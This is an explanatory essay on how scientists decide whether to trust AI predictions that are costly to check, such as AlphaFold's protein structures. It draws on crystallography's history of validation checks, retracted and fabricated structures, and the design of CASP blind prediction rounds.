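# How scientific communities calibrate trust in AI predictions they cannot easily check

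## What it means to trust a prediction that is costly to check

AI systems now predict the shapes of proteins, the effects of genetic mutations and the properties of materials that nobody has yet made. They make these predictions far faster than laboratories can test them, so researchers in many fields regularly have to decide whether to act on a result that no one has checked. Statisticians and philosophers, as well as laboratories, face the problem of how a field makes that decision and whether it keeps checking once most of the predictions turn out right.

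Suppose a biologist wants to block a protein that a bacterium needs to survive. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, called its structure, which largely determines what the protein can do. If the biologist knew the structure, she could look for a pocket on its surface where a drug molecule might lodge. No one has measured it, but the public database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, includes a prediction for this protein among its more than 200 million. In seconds, she can download the predicted positions of the protein's atoms, with a score estimating how accurate each part is. To test the prediction, she would have to produce the protein in quantity, purify it and determine its structure by experiment, which could take months and might fail.

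A predicted protein structure and a measured one look much alike on a screen. To measure a structure, researchers record a signal from a physical sample, such as the pattern X-rays form when they scatter from a crystal of the protein. They may misread the signal, but it did come from the molecule. AlphaFold computes a structure from the protein's amino acid sequence, using regularities found in related sequences and previously measured structures. If a protein does something its relatives do not, the prediction may well miss it, though an experiment may reveal it.

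Suppose that she does run the experiment. Her measurement then serves as ground truth, the independent result against which to judge the prediction, and the comparison is a verification: a check of one particular output against evidence that does not come from the system that made it. Validation is a broader exercise, in which a field tests a method on many cases with known answers to establish how accurate it is. Validation tells the biologist how AlphaFold does on proteins in general. It leaves open whether this structure is right. (Engineers use the words differently. In the definitions that Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, quote, verification means checking that a program faithfully represents its mathematical model, and validation means comparing the model with the real world.)

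A validation can also make a method look more reliable than it is. One cause is data leakage, in which the training data contain the test answers or close relatives of them, so a good result partly reflects memorization. Another is distribution shift, in which people use a system on cases that differ from those they tested it on. For example, a method that did well on rigid, well-studied proteins may do worse on flexible, obscure ones.

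Trust is an attitude, while reliance means acting on an output without checking it. Either often occurs without the other. A biologist who seriously doubts a prediction may still order drug compounds based on it because she has no time for the experiment, and a colleague who has no doubts may run the experiment anyway because a journal requires it. Psychologists who study automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine over other available evidence, are mostly concerned with reliance.

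### Confidence scores that are wrong and still useful

A system's confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often its predictions are right. If a system assigns 90% confidence to each of 1,000 predictions, about 900 should be right. If experiments later show that only 850 are, the system is overconfident by five percentage points, and a user who planned for 100 errors has 150.

The same score may still be excellent at discrimination, which means ranking better outputs above worse ones. Suppose that 90% is a rounded figure, and that the system actually gave 90.2% to each of the 850 right predictions and 89.8% to each of the 150 wrong ones. Sorting by score would put every right prediction ahead of every wrong one, which is a perfect ranking, even though the scores are badly off as probabilities because predictions at 89.8% never succeed. In a more realistic case, the success rate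 might be 85% among predictions marked 90%, 60% among those marked 70%, and 35% among those marked 50%. These scores are all too high, but predictions with higher scores still succeed more often.

Correcting such a score is easy. Relabel 90 as 85, 70 as 60 and 50 as 35, and it becomes calibrated. The relabelling keeps the order, so discrimination stays as it was. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove this for any correction that never reverses the order of two scores. Whatever group of predictions a cut-off on the new score picks out, some cut-off on the old score would have picked out too. The usual measure of discrimination, the AUC, therefore does not change, apart from the treatment of ties. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.)

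They also give an example of the opposite failure. Half of the cases have a 90% chance of turning out positive, and the other half have a 10% chance. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, since half of all cases do turn out positive, but cannot tell one case from another. This forecaster gets a Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) of 0.25, while someone who knew which kind each case was would get 0.09. Relabelling the forecasts cannot close that gap, because they contain no information about which kind each case is. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026), a comparison of classification methods, therefore treats discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart, as the hard part and calibration as the fixable part. In its results, two long-established methods, logistic regression and support vector machines, gave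 well-calibrated probabilities but ranked only 15th to 17th for discrimination.

However, researchers can correct a model's calibration only if they already know some of the true outcomes. To learn that predictions made with 90% confidence are right 85% of the time, they must test a sample of predictions, preferably ones not used in training. This is difficult when outcomes are hard to check, but researchers often neglect calibration even when outcomes are on record. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which discrimination was reported for 63% of prediction models and calibration for only 36%.

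How much this matters depends on the decision. If the biologist has fifty predicted structures and can test only five, she only needs a good ranking. If she is deciding whether to skip the experiment, she needs to know the risk of error, so the number itself has to be right.

### What a check costs

Weather forecasters can check every forecast within days, including those that nobody doubted, by comparing it with the weather that followed. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2025) discusses SEEDS, an AI system that expands a handful of conventional forecasts into an ensemble of typically 512. Anyone sceptical of its output can compare it with measured temperatures two weeks later.

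Mathematicians can check some results even more quickly. If someone writes a proof in a formal language, a program can test each step against the rules of logic, and anyone can run the program again. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what its author meant.

To check a predicted protein structure or new material, somebody has to make the protein or material and measure it. Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, argues that AI has moved the bottleneck in research from producing hypotheses to verifying them, since laboratory experiments and clinical trials do not speed up at the same rate. A thousand laboratories, each solving one structure every day, would need more than 500 years to work through AlphaFold's database. Testing every prediction would also make little sense because, as Song (2026) observes in *Examining the Reliability of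 AI Predictive Knowledge*, it would cancel the gain in speed that people built the systems to achieve.

The difficulty of checking also affects which predictions get checked. Forecasters see how all their forecasts turn out, but structural biologists can check predictions only for proteins that someone chose to study, perhaps because they are linked to a disease or crystallise easily. The success rate for those proteins may not hold for the rest.

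### What could justify trust in an opaque method

At the 75th Lindau Nobel Laureate Meeting in summer 2026, Klara Bonneau, a young researcher who works on neural-network models of protein motion, asked a panel of laureates whether scientists should learn to trust predictions they cannot trace. Trust in science has historically been tied to being able to reproduce a result and trace how it came about. Mihai (2026) reports the discussion in *AI Is Changing Science*.

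Philosophers call what worried Bonneau epistemic opacity. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person who does not, at the time, know every element of it that is relevant to knowing the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if a being of that person's kind could never know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which take too many steps too quickly for any group of people to follow. Humans therefore have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, which he called the "anthropocentric predicament". The problem is worse with neural networks. People at least write a simulation's equations, whereas in a deep network, as Rathkopf points out, it is unclear whether any single parameter represents anything.

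The obvious remedy is to find out how the method works. The physicist Anne L'Huillier, another of the Lindau panellists, gave an example of why this helps. She and her colleagues saw atoms in intense laser light emit unexpected high-frequency bursts. Simulations eventually reproduced the effect, but in her view nobody understood it until physicists had a simplified model they could picture. That model then helped them pursue extremely short light pulses in the laboratory. Researchers have built tools that aim to make neural networks understandable in a similar way. One of them, LIME, fits a simple model around a single prediction. If a program diagnoses flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

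Such tools may not support much trust. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly accurate model with a perfectly faithful explanation would not show that the model works the way nature does. Accuracy means that the model's predictions match nature's outcomes, and faithfulness means that the explanation matches the model. The gap may not matter to a biologist who only wants the right structure, but then the explanation does little to help her judge whether she has it.

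Durán and Formanek instead look outside the method for reasons to trust it. Their position, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from that machine makes another good cup more likely, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine does not, and the drinker need not know how either machine works. Durán and Formanek list four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation in the engineers' sense, agreement between differently built models, the past successes and failures of the techniques involved, and expert knowledge. Their example of agreement is a pair of simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which tracked individuals and the other whole subpopulations. The two closely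 agreed on when infections would peak but differed by 5 to 10% in how many people the epidemic would affect. The modellers attributed this difference to the second simulation's cruder picture of human contact.

A record of past successes is a large part of computational reliabilism, but its defenders also require the methods for judging reliability to be reliable themselves. They concede that they cannot say where the resulting chain of checks ends.

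A tally of past successes would be weak support by itself, because it is a reason to expect more only if the new cases resemble the old ones in the respects that affect performance. This is the problem of distribution shift again, and Rathkopf stresses that judging the resemblance takes knowledge of the subject. The philosopher Ramón Alvarado goes further, arguing that rigorous use of a model requires knowing how and why it fails, and that in a deep network no one can generally trace an error to the step that caused it. Rathkopf replies that the whole workflow should be assessed, not the model alone. AlphaFold 3, the version that also handles other molecules, sometimes predicts a compact shape for a stretch of protein that has no stable shape. But it also ranks its candidate structures, penalises those in which atoms overlap, and gives doubtful regions low confidence scores. Biologists can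 interpret these scores because they know from other work that shapeless stretches exist. This seems a good answer for proteins, but it would help much less in a young field. Rathkopf accepts that a reliable workflow may be impossible where established knowledge is lacking.

John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, made a similar argument at Lindau. He said scientists have long worked with things they could not fully explain, such as the conditions that make a particular protein crystallise. In his view, trust begins with testing, and users need to know what was in the training set, what the developers held out of it, and whether the test cases resemble the way working scientists will use the system. He also called for tests on future data, because developers train a system on past data and scientists apply it to later problems.

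There is a strong case for testing predictions on structures first measured after training ended, because those structures cannot have been in the training set. This rules out the most obvious form of leakage, but some can still occur because a newly solved protein may be almost a copy of an old one. The test also depends on new measurements, so if laboratories respond to good predictions by measuring less, they will have less data to check whether the predictions are still good.

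A high test score can also mislead when the categories are unsound. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) examines a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminal or non-criminal from about 1,850 identity photographs. It reached an AUC of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance, which suggested that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán argues that the network still gave no grounds for believing that a given person was a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network's categories had no connection with what researchers know about either.

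The face classifier lacked any fit with a field's other results. Song treats such fit as the main source of reliability, borrowing from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and her co-authors the image of a "tangle" of measurements, instruments, models and concepts that support and constrain one another. On this view, AlphaFold is reliable because it grew out of decades of experimental structures and because its predictions work when other researchers use them. Song adds that each prediction, even from a good model, needs its own connections to be reliable. The biologist can look for such a connection before she measures anything, by checking whether mutations known to disable the protein fall near the predicted pocket.

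Durán describes how, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a team used BenevolentAI's software, which links data on drugs, genes and diseases, to propose the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment. Other researchers objected that the drug's known mechanism could weaken the body's defences against viruses, especially in patients with poor immunity. The team accepted limits on the proposal, and further laboratory tests supported it. Checking the proposal against existing knowledge exposed a danger that the software's output had not made plain, but experiments were needed to settle whether the drug was worth using.

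The same is true of the tangle around AlphaFold. Some of the strongest evidence Song cites comes from comparisons with experimental structures, so fit seems to spread the benefit of verification more than it replaces it. There is also a risk that, as later studies use the predictions, two results may agree because both depend on the same model.

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe three illusions that can arise when a scientific community comes to trust such tools. In an illusion of explanatory depth, scientists mistake predicting something well for understanding it. The biologist may have a precise shape for her protein without knowing how the chain folds into it. In an illusion of exploratory breadth, researchers believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those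 that suit AI tools. A department with plenty of predicted structures, for example, might drift towards questions that a static shape can answer. In an illusion of objectivity, people treat a tool as having no standpoint, although it reflects its training data and its makers' choices. Messeri and Crockett compare the outcome to a field planted with a single crop, which is efficient but easily ruined by one pest.

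Messeri and Crockett's evidence is partly indirect. In the experiments they review, online participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it more highly, and students overestimated what they knew after answering test questions with AI help. It is plausible, but a further step, to apply these results to specialists working on their own subject. The concern applies to accurate systems as much as to poor ones. Messeri and Crockett argue that more sophisticated models will not cure these illusions of understanding, because users are mistaken about their own grasp of the subject. For example, a biologist whose last fifty predicted structures all held up has had few occasions to discover the limits of her own understanding.

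## How protein crystallographers learned to check their own models

Long before AI could predict protein structures well, crystallographers had trouble telling which of their own results to rely on. They had physical evidence for every structure but had to interpret it, and in the mid-1980s they began to realise that some published structures were badly wrong. Gore, Velankar and Kleywegt (2012), in *Implementing an X-ray validation pipeline for the Protein Data Bank*, estimate that the field then took "some 25 years" to agree on how to check structures and to make the checks compulsory. The Protein Data Bank (PDB) is the public archive of experimentally determined structures.

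### From crystal to model

To solve a structure, crystallographers grow a crystal in which many copies of the protein line up in a regular array, then fire a beam of X-rays at it. The X-rays scatter into a pattern of spots, called reflections. The brightness of each spot gives the amplitude of the wave that made it. Crystallographers also need the wave's phase, meaning where its peaks fall relative to those of the other waves, but the detector does not record it. RCSB PDB's *Guide to Understanding PDB Data* describes the usual ways to recover the phases. Researchers can borrow them from a similar structure that someone has already solved, or add heavy atoms to the crystal and work out the phases from the small changes these cause.

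A computer can use the amplitudes and phases to calculate an electron density map, which shows where electrons are concentrated in the crystal. Crystallographers build a model of the protein's atoms into this map, and a refinement program then shifts the atoms to improve the model's fit to the data.

How much judgement it takes to build a model depends on the resolution, the finest detail in the data, which crystallographers measure in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). At 1 Å, individual atoms are easy to see. At 3 Å or worse, the electron-density map shows only the basic contours of the protein chain, and the crystallographer must infer where the atoms are. No formula turns the data into a model, and *On vital aid* (Kleywegt, 2009) observes that no two crystallographers will ever produce identical final models from the same data.

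The traditional measure of fit is the R value. A program calculates from the model what the amplitude of each reflection should be and compares it with the observed amplitude:

R = Σ |F(obs) − F(calc)| / Σ F(obs)

Here F(obs) is the observed amplitude, F(calc) is the amplitude calculated from the model, and the sums run over all reflections. Suppose there were only three reflections, with observed amplitudes of 100, 60 and 40, and the model gave 90, 66 and 44. The absolute differences would add up to 20 and the observed amplitudes to 200, so R would be 0.10. A perfect fit gives 0. According to RCSB PDB, atoms placed at random give about 0.63, and a typical structure has an R of about 0.20.

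Refinement programs adjust the model to reduce much the same disagreement that R measures. Every atom has three coordinates and usually a number for how blurred its position is, so a protein model has thousands of numbers to adjust. Worse resolution means fewer data. A crystal that gives data to 4 Å yields about an eighth as many reflections as it would at 2 Å. When data are scarce, a program can lower R by fitting noise or by letting some errors compensate for others. According to teaching slides from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, R can look very good while the model fits the map terribly.

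In 1995, Kleywegt and his colleague Alwyn Jones described a protein model they had deliberately built backwards through its map and then refined. Kleywegt recounts that even this "insane" model reached a pleasing R value and had respectable bond lengths.

### Backward chains and withheld data

Other crystallographers had already traced a chain backwards by accident. In the late 1980s, groups in Los Angeles and Uppsala were both studying RuBisCO, the enzyme plants use to capture carbon dioxide. The Los Angeles group traced the chain of the enzyme's small subunit through the map in essentially the wrong direction. The Uppsala group built it correctly and defended its model with evidence that did not depend on refinement. For example, the heavy atoms in the crystal were next to amino acids that could plausibly bind them, and the subunit had a well-defined core of water-repelling amino acids,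 as a folded protein should.

This was one of several serious errors that came to light at about the same time. In *Between objectivity and subjectivity*, Brändén and Jones (1990) warned that errors in protein structures could be hard to identify, and said crystallographers were responsible for keeping incorrect structures out of the literature. To do that, crystallographers still needed tests that a wrong model would fail.

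Kleywegt explains what such a test requires. If crystallographers compare a model with the data and prior knowledge they used to build it, they learn only whether they did the fitting competently. He calls this a weak test. In a strong test, they compare the model with information that played no part in its construction, as the Uppsala group did. (Crystallographers call both kinds "validation", although they are checking one model rather than a method.)

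In 1992 Axel Brünger found a strong way to test a model using the diffraction data themselves. Before refinement, the crystallographer sets aside some of the reflections, typically 5 to 10%, and the program refines the model against the rest. Applying the R formula to only the withheld reflections gives the free R value. If refinement has brought the model closer to the real molecule, the model should also predict the withheld reflections better, but if refinement has only fitted noise, R will fall while free R stays high. A typical free R is about 0.26, a little above the typical R. The procedure is in effect a small blind test within each experiment, and people who predict structures later applied the same principle to whole proteins. Crystallographers were slow to adopt free R. *PDB_REDO* (2012), a paper on software for re-refining old structures, notes that many researchers still worked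 without it until the mid-1990s.

The shape of the protein's backbone provided another strong test. The backbone can rotate about two bonds in each amino acid, but most combinations of the two angles would make atoms collide. In accurate structures, the amino acids therefore cluster in a few areas of a Ramachandran plot, which charts one angle against the other. Refinement programs rarely controlled these angles, so a model with many amino acids outside the usual areas was probably wrong somewhere. PROCHECK, released in 1993 when the PDB held only about 1,000 structures, was the first widely used program to run this check. In *A New Generation of Crystallographic Validation Tools for the Protein Data Bank* (2011), Read, Adams and colleagues plotted 582,000 amino acids from good structures. More than half of the chart was empty, and only one amino acid in 2,000 fell outside the outermost contour.

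### The mirror-image transporters

Free R and PROCHECK had been available for years when Chang and Roth published a structure of MsbA from the bacterium *E. coli* in 2001. MsbA is a transporter, a protein that moves molecules across a cell membrane. By 2005 Chang's group had published two more structures of MsbA and two of EmrE, an unrelated transporter, and all five structures were wrong.

*Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (Jeffrey, 2009) reconstructed what had happened. The group had used heavy atoms to find the phases. Reflections come in pairs on opposite sides of the diffraction pattern, and heavy atoms make one member of a pair slightly stronger than the other. A program written in the laboratory swapped the members of each pair while converting brightness into amplitude, so every difference between them had the wrong sign.

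Many mistakes at this stage make the map unreadable, so crystallographers notice them, but this one left the map readable. When software locates the heavy atoms, it finds two arrangements that fit the data equally well, one the mirror image of the other. Normally only the true arrangement gives a readable map, so the choice is easy. With the signs reversed, only the mirror-image arrangement gives a readable map, and that map shows a mirror image of the protein.

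To test how easily someone could miss this, Jeffrey reversed the signs in good data from two other proteins and ran standard software. The usual quality statistics barely changed. For one protein, with data at 1.8 Å, the reversed map would have fitted only mirror-image amino acids, which cells do not normally build into proteins. A crystallographer could hardly have overlooked that. For the other, at 3.8 Å, the direction of the helices' twist was still visible. When Jeffrey recalculated that map at 4.5 Å, the resolution of the first MsbA study, the direction became very difficult to detect.

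Chang's group therefore built a protein of normal handedness into a mirror-image map. Essentially every atom was in the wrong position, although many of the helices were in roughly the right places relative to the map. The density between the helices was broken, and the group connected them in the wrong order.

The high free R of a single model of MsbA from *E. coli* was a warning sign. It was near the top of the range for structures at comparable resolution, which in late 2007 ran from 22 to 45%, with a mean of 33%. The group attributed this to disorder in the crystal and replaced the single model with 16 overlapping copies, which multiplied the number of adjustable parameters by 16 when data were already scarce. Free R fell by seven percentage points, but R fell further, and the gap between them widened from seven points to eleven, which is a sign of overfitting.

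Two other choices made the R values look better. The group chose its test reflections at random, even though the crystals contained several copies of the protein related by symmetry. The symmetry linked some test reflections to ones used in refinement, so information about them leaked into the fitting. Jeffrey says the size of this effect is hard to estimate. The group also left out weak reflections. When researchers later refined the corrected MsbA structures with and without such a cut-off, the cut-off removed up to 32% of the reflections and lowered the R values by as much as four points.

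As a result, free R could no longer distinguish correct structures from incorrect ones. Some of the corrected structures, refined as single models, have free R values similar to those of the incorrect structures refined as many copies. In Jeffrey's view, getting free R into the "publishable range" seems to have mattered more than looking carefully at how the model fitted the map.

Comparison with a related protein would not have shown conclusively whether the structures were correct either. Part of MsbA resembles part of another bacterial protein, HisP, whose structure was already known. Jeffrey found that the correct *E. coli* structure matched HisP over 90 positions and the incorrect one over only 44. But for MsbA from *Salmonella*, the incorrect structure matched HisP better than the correct one. The group knew about the resemblance before it built its models, which may have influenced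 how it built them.

The five papers also seemed to support one another. Each structure had its own experimental data, but the group evidently let the earlier models influence how it interpreted the later maps. Dauter, Wlodawer and colleagues regard this kind of expectation bias as one of the most common causes of flawed structures, along with poor training and negligence (*Avoidable errors in deposited macromolecular structures*, 2014).

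Other crystallographers could do little to check the structures. The group had deposited the position of only one atom per amino acid for the first structure, and experimental data for only one of the five. Without the data, nobody outside the laboratory could recalculate the maps. The errors emerged in 2006, when Dawson and Locher published evidence against the MsbA structures and Tate published evidence against those of EmrE. Chang's group retracted all five papers and published corrected structures in late 2007. Jeffrey points out that the group deposited only one atom per amino acid for the corrected structures too.

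### A fabricated structure and a new rule

Chang's group had made an honest mistake, but other structures have been fabricated. In 2006 *Nature* published three structures of C3b, a human immune protein, from different laboratories. When researchers compared them, one differed from the other two and had physically unlikely features. Suspicion spread to about a dozen structures from the same lead scientist, and the US Office of Research Integrity later confirmed fabrication. *Community recommendations on cryoEM data archiving and validation* (Kleywegt, Adams and colleagues, 2024) briefly describes the case. Someone who invents a structure can also calculate a set of reflections to match it, so R and free R will both look fine. Researchers caught this one because other laboratories had independently solved the same protein.

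Crystallographers had complained since at least the 1990s that journals did not enforce their own rules on sharing data. From 1 February 2008, the PDB required anyone depositing a crystal structure to also deposit the X-ray data. Kleywegt and colleagues say the C3b case led directly to this rule, and the MsbA retractions, which came at about the same time, had exposed the same weakness. In *Case-controlled structure validation*, Read and Kleywegt (2009) looked at 38,860 protein crystal structures in the archive in December 2007 and found that only 23,352, about 60%, had deposited data consistent with the model.

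Anyone with the deposited data can recalculate an electron density map and look for mistakes, or try to build a better model. Read and Kleywegt note that even an automatic procedure can improve the average structure. In *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB*, Terwilliger and Bricogne (2014) argue that researchers should keep reinterpreting old structures, particularly because the deposited data have also helped programmers improve the software.

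In April 2008 the PDB's partner organisations brought together a Validation Task Force of specialists to decide which checks every structure should undergo. Most people who use protein structures are not crystallographers and cannot be expected to know what a good value is for each statistic, so in the task force's report Read and colleagues recommended converting the main scores into percentiles, calculated both against the whole archive and against structures of similar resolution. A biologist choosing between structures of the same protein wants the best one, whatever its resolution, so the comparison with the whole archive is more useful to her. Comparison with structures of similar resolution better shows a referee whether the crystallographers did well with the data they had. The task force also wanted editors and referees to see a short summary of the results before publication. It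 said its checks would have flagged all the notorious wrong structures it discussed, although its members already knew about those cases when they chose the checks.

The PDB has produced reports along these lines for new crystal structures since 2013, and later added them for old ones. *Validation of Structures in the Protein Data Bank* (Gore, Sanz García and colleagues, 2017) describes the process. Depositors receive a preliminary report while they can still correct the model. An official version can then go to the journal's referees, and the PDB publishes it when it releases the structure. The report covers free R, atoms that are too close together, unusual backbone and side-chain shapes, and amino acids that fit the density poorly. The PDB also recalculates R and free R from the deposited data, so readers can compare its values with the depositor's.

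A flag in the report does not prove an error. For instance, one amino acid in the protein annexin always falls outside the usual areas of the Ramachandran plot because it helps hold a calcium ion. A bad report also does not necessarily keep a structure out of the archive. Kleywegt wrote in 2009 that there was no way to exclude even highly suspicious models, so users had to look at the evidence themselves.

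### When passing the check becomes the aim

Depositors who can see their scores in advance can work on the scores instead of the structure. Smart, Horský and colleagues (2018), some of whom are PDB staff, warn in *Worldwide Protein Data Bank validation information* that a "clean report" can become an aim in itself. One simple trick is to delete the parts of the model that the report flags. This makes the report look better, but it slightly raises the free R and only makes the model less complete.

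The Ramachandran plot is a strong test only if it wasn't used to build the model. At low resolution, the map shows little about the backbone, so crystallographers are tempted to have the refinement program push the angles into the plot's favoured areas. The finished model will then do well on the plot whether or not it is right. Using prior knowledge in this way can still be sensible. Richardson, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Model validation*, advise crystallographers to build low-resolution structures as more regular than they look, because better data nearly always show that they are. But anyone who takes this advice needs another test of whether the backbone is correct.

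Richardson's group has developed a program, CaBLAM, for checking low-resolution models. At a resolution of 3 Å or worse, the small bumps that show which way the backbone's oxygen atoms point mostly disappear from the map, and crystallographers often turn sections of the backbone the wrong way round. In one fairly common error, three oxygens in a row point in the same direction where they should alternate. CaBLAM uses the path of the central carbon atoms, the most reliable feature of a low-resolution model, to work out what regular structure the errors may obscure.

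Errors can also build up where nobody is checking. The bond between two amino acids usually has an extended shape, called *trans*. Except before the amino acid proline, only about one bond in 3,000 has the compact shape, called *cis*. Yet Richardson and colleagues report that over about ten years, more than 10% of structures contained at least 30 times too many of these *cis* bonds. The compact shape sometimes fits patchy density slightly better, so software repeatedly used it, and nobody tracked the total. After a researcher pointed out the problem in 2015, the main programs began to flag these bonds.

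Richardson's group writes, "The goal is few outliers, not zero," and asks that at least one person look at the map and at each of the worst outliers. Dauter and colleagues describe a series of 20 structures of the enzyme proteinase K that apparently went through refinement without anyone looking at them. In one, more than 20 side chains lay outside density that was very clear at 1.0 Å, and the others had errors of the same type.

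### Whether structures got better

Protein structures did improve on most measures, though it is hard to say how much the checks contributed. Because crystallographers have moved on to larger and more difficult proteins, Read and Kleywegt compared 210 structures deposited between 1972 and 1987 with later ones of similar size and resolution. Every measure they could compare improved greatly by 1988–1992, and most have improved more slowly since. Much of the early gain therefore came before free R and PROCHECK existed. PROCHECK's overall score stopped improving in about 2000, while scores on a stricter version of the Ramachandran test kept improving. Read and Kleywegt suspect that the standards PROCHECK set in 1993 had become too easy to meet.

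There is better evidence for the effect of MolProbity, a program released in late 2002 that adds the hydrogen atoms crystallographers usually leave out and counts how many atoms overlap badly. *MolProbity*, the paper that describes the program, reports that before 2002, when there was no practical way to measure these clashes, their average number stayed level even though other aspects of quality were improving. Richardson and colleagues found that in structures of medium resolution the average then fell from 11 per 1,000 atoms to 4. The timing suggests that the check made a difference, though some of the fall may have come from nudging atoms just far enough apart to avoid being flagged, which Richardson's group says does nothing for biological understanding.

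Smart and colleagues found that geometry scores improved steadily, but fit to the map did not. The median share of amino acids that fit their density poorly rose from under 2% before 1997 to about 4% in 2007, then fell to about 3%. Harder structures may explain the rise. Another group had credited the PDB's reports with improvements between 2012 and 2015, but Smart and colleagues point out that quality was already rising, so the effect of the reports is hard to isolate.

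Brzezinski, Dauter and colleagues (2020) conducted the largest survey, *On the evolution of the quality of macromolecular models in the PDB*, which ranked 141,154 structures on a combination of free R, fit to density and geometry. They found that quality improved rapidly in the archive's first two decades, stagnated for several years in the 2000s, and improved substantially over the decade to 2019. Depositors see largely the same scores in their reports, so the survey cannot fully distinguish better models from models better adapted to the tests.

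An old complaint was that the most prestigious journals published the worst structures. Read and Kleywegt found that most of the difference in quality disappeared once they allowed for the larger proteins and lower resolution of the structures in those journals. Brzezinski and colleagues compared structures of similar resolution and still found that quality had been lower in higher-impact journals 20 years before their study, but that the correlation had disappeared by 2018.

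Better average scores have not made errors rare. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Coronavirus Structural Task Force, a group of specialists, examined new structures of the virus's proteins. Gao, Thorn and Thorn (2023), in *Errors in structural biology are not the exception*, describe a mistake in an earlier structure of the enzyme that copies the genome of the related SARS virus. The researchers who built that model had put nine amino acids in the wrong positions in a region where the map was unclear. At least 12 structures of the SARS-CoV-2 enzyme used the model as a template, directly or indirectly, and the mistake persisted even when the new maps were sharp enough to reveal it. Most of the entries were corrected only after the task force published the details. AlphaFold learned from structures in the same archive, and Gao and colleagues note that the reliability of its predictions depends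 on the accuracy of those structures.

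## CASP and the practice of blind prediction

Every two years since 1994, the organisers of CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, have given research groups the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved but not published, or will soon solve. The groups submit predictions before the structures become public, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results. This blind test resembles free R, for which crystallographers hold back a few reflections from the program that refines the model, but CASP holds back whole structures. The 2020 round persuaded many biologists that AlphaFold worked. By 2026 most predictions for ordinary proteins were right, and the organisers had to decide how much effort to keep devoting to these proteins.

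### One round, step by step

A CASP round depends on structural biologists willing to withhold a new structure for a few months. In the call for targets for CASP17, the 2026 round, the organizers invited them to propose structures by 10 July and deliver the atomic coordinates by 1 September. Until the predictions had been submitted, the biologists could not show the structure in a paper, a preprint or a conference talk, and the PDB could not release it. In return, they could co-author articles in the journal issue that reports the results.

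The organisers post the sequences on a website as targets, and anyone can register to predict them. CASP (2026) scheduled the first targets for the week of 27 April, the last for no later than 31 July, and the end of the season for 31 August. A group normally submits up to five models of a target, starting with the one it considers best. Automated servers have a shorter deadline, typically about three days for complexes. The organisers also planned a shorter deadline for some targets made of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that folds into various shapes, because laboratories can solve some RNA structures very quickly, so an answer might appear elsewhere sooner.

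CASP tests predictions of complexes, which are made of several chains, in two stages. Groups first receive only the sequences and must work out the stoichiometry, meaning how many copies of each chain the complex contains. The organisers then reveal these numbers and the groups predict again. Before 2024, CASP always supplied this information. A biologist without a structure may not know it, so the earlier scores probably overstated the methods' ability somewhat. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that when the organisers first withheld the stoichiometry, many groups worked out the right numbers for about 70% of targets, usually by looking at related complexes.

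A separate team of assessors judges each category. Assessors may not compete in the category they judge, and participants may not contact them. Assessors can add new measures of accuracy, but where possible they also apply those of the previous round, so that a change in measures is not mistaken for progress. Groups must submit a description of their method to be recognized by the assessors or to give a talk at the conference.

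Even a blind test needs a sound scoring rule. In *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found a loophole in the standard scoring software. When a model had more chains than its target, the software paired each target chain with its best match in the model and ignored the chains left over. A group could therefore have submitted several alternative arrangements in one file and received credit for the best. For these cases, the assessors compared model and target in both directions and kept the lower score. They also changed the scoring of antibodies bound to antigens. An antibody's chains always fit together in much the same way, so a model could score well on the contacts between them while putting the antibody in the wrong place.

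### What GDT_TS measures

For single proteins, the best-known score is GDT_TS, the "total score" of the global distance test. A program lays the predicted chain over the experimental one and counts how many amino acids are close to their true positions, going by the central carbon atom of each. It uses four cut-offs, 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å, finds the best overlay for each, and averages the four percentages:

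GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

Suppose a protein has 100 amino acids, and a model places 60 of them within 1 Å of the right position, 80 within 2 Å, 92 within 4 Å and all 100 within 8 Å. The score is (60 + 80 + 92 + 100) / 4, or 83. A perfect match would score 100.

Two models with the same score can be wrong in different ways. If 90 of 100 amino acids are within 1 Å and the other ten are more than 8 Å away, all four percentages are 90 and so is the score. If 60 are within 1 Å and all 100 are within 2 Å, the percentages are 60, 100, 100 and 100, which also average 90. A biologist looking for a drug-binding pocket could work with the second model, but the first would be useless to her if the ten misplaced amino acids lined the pocket.

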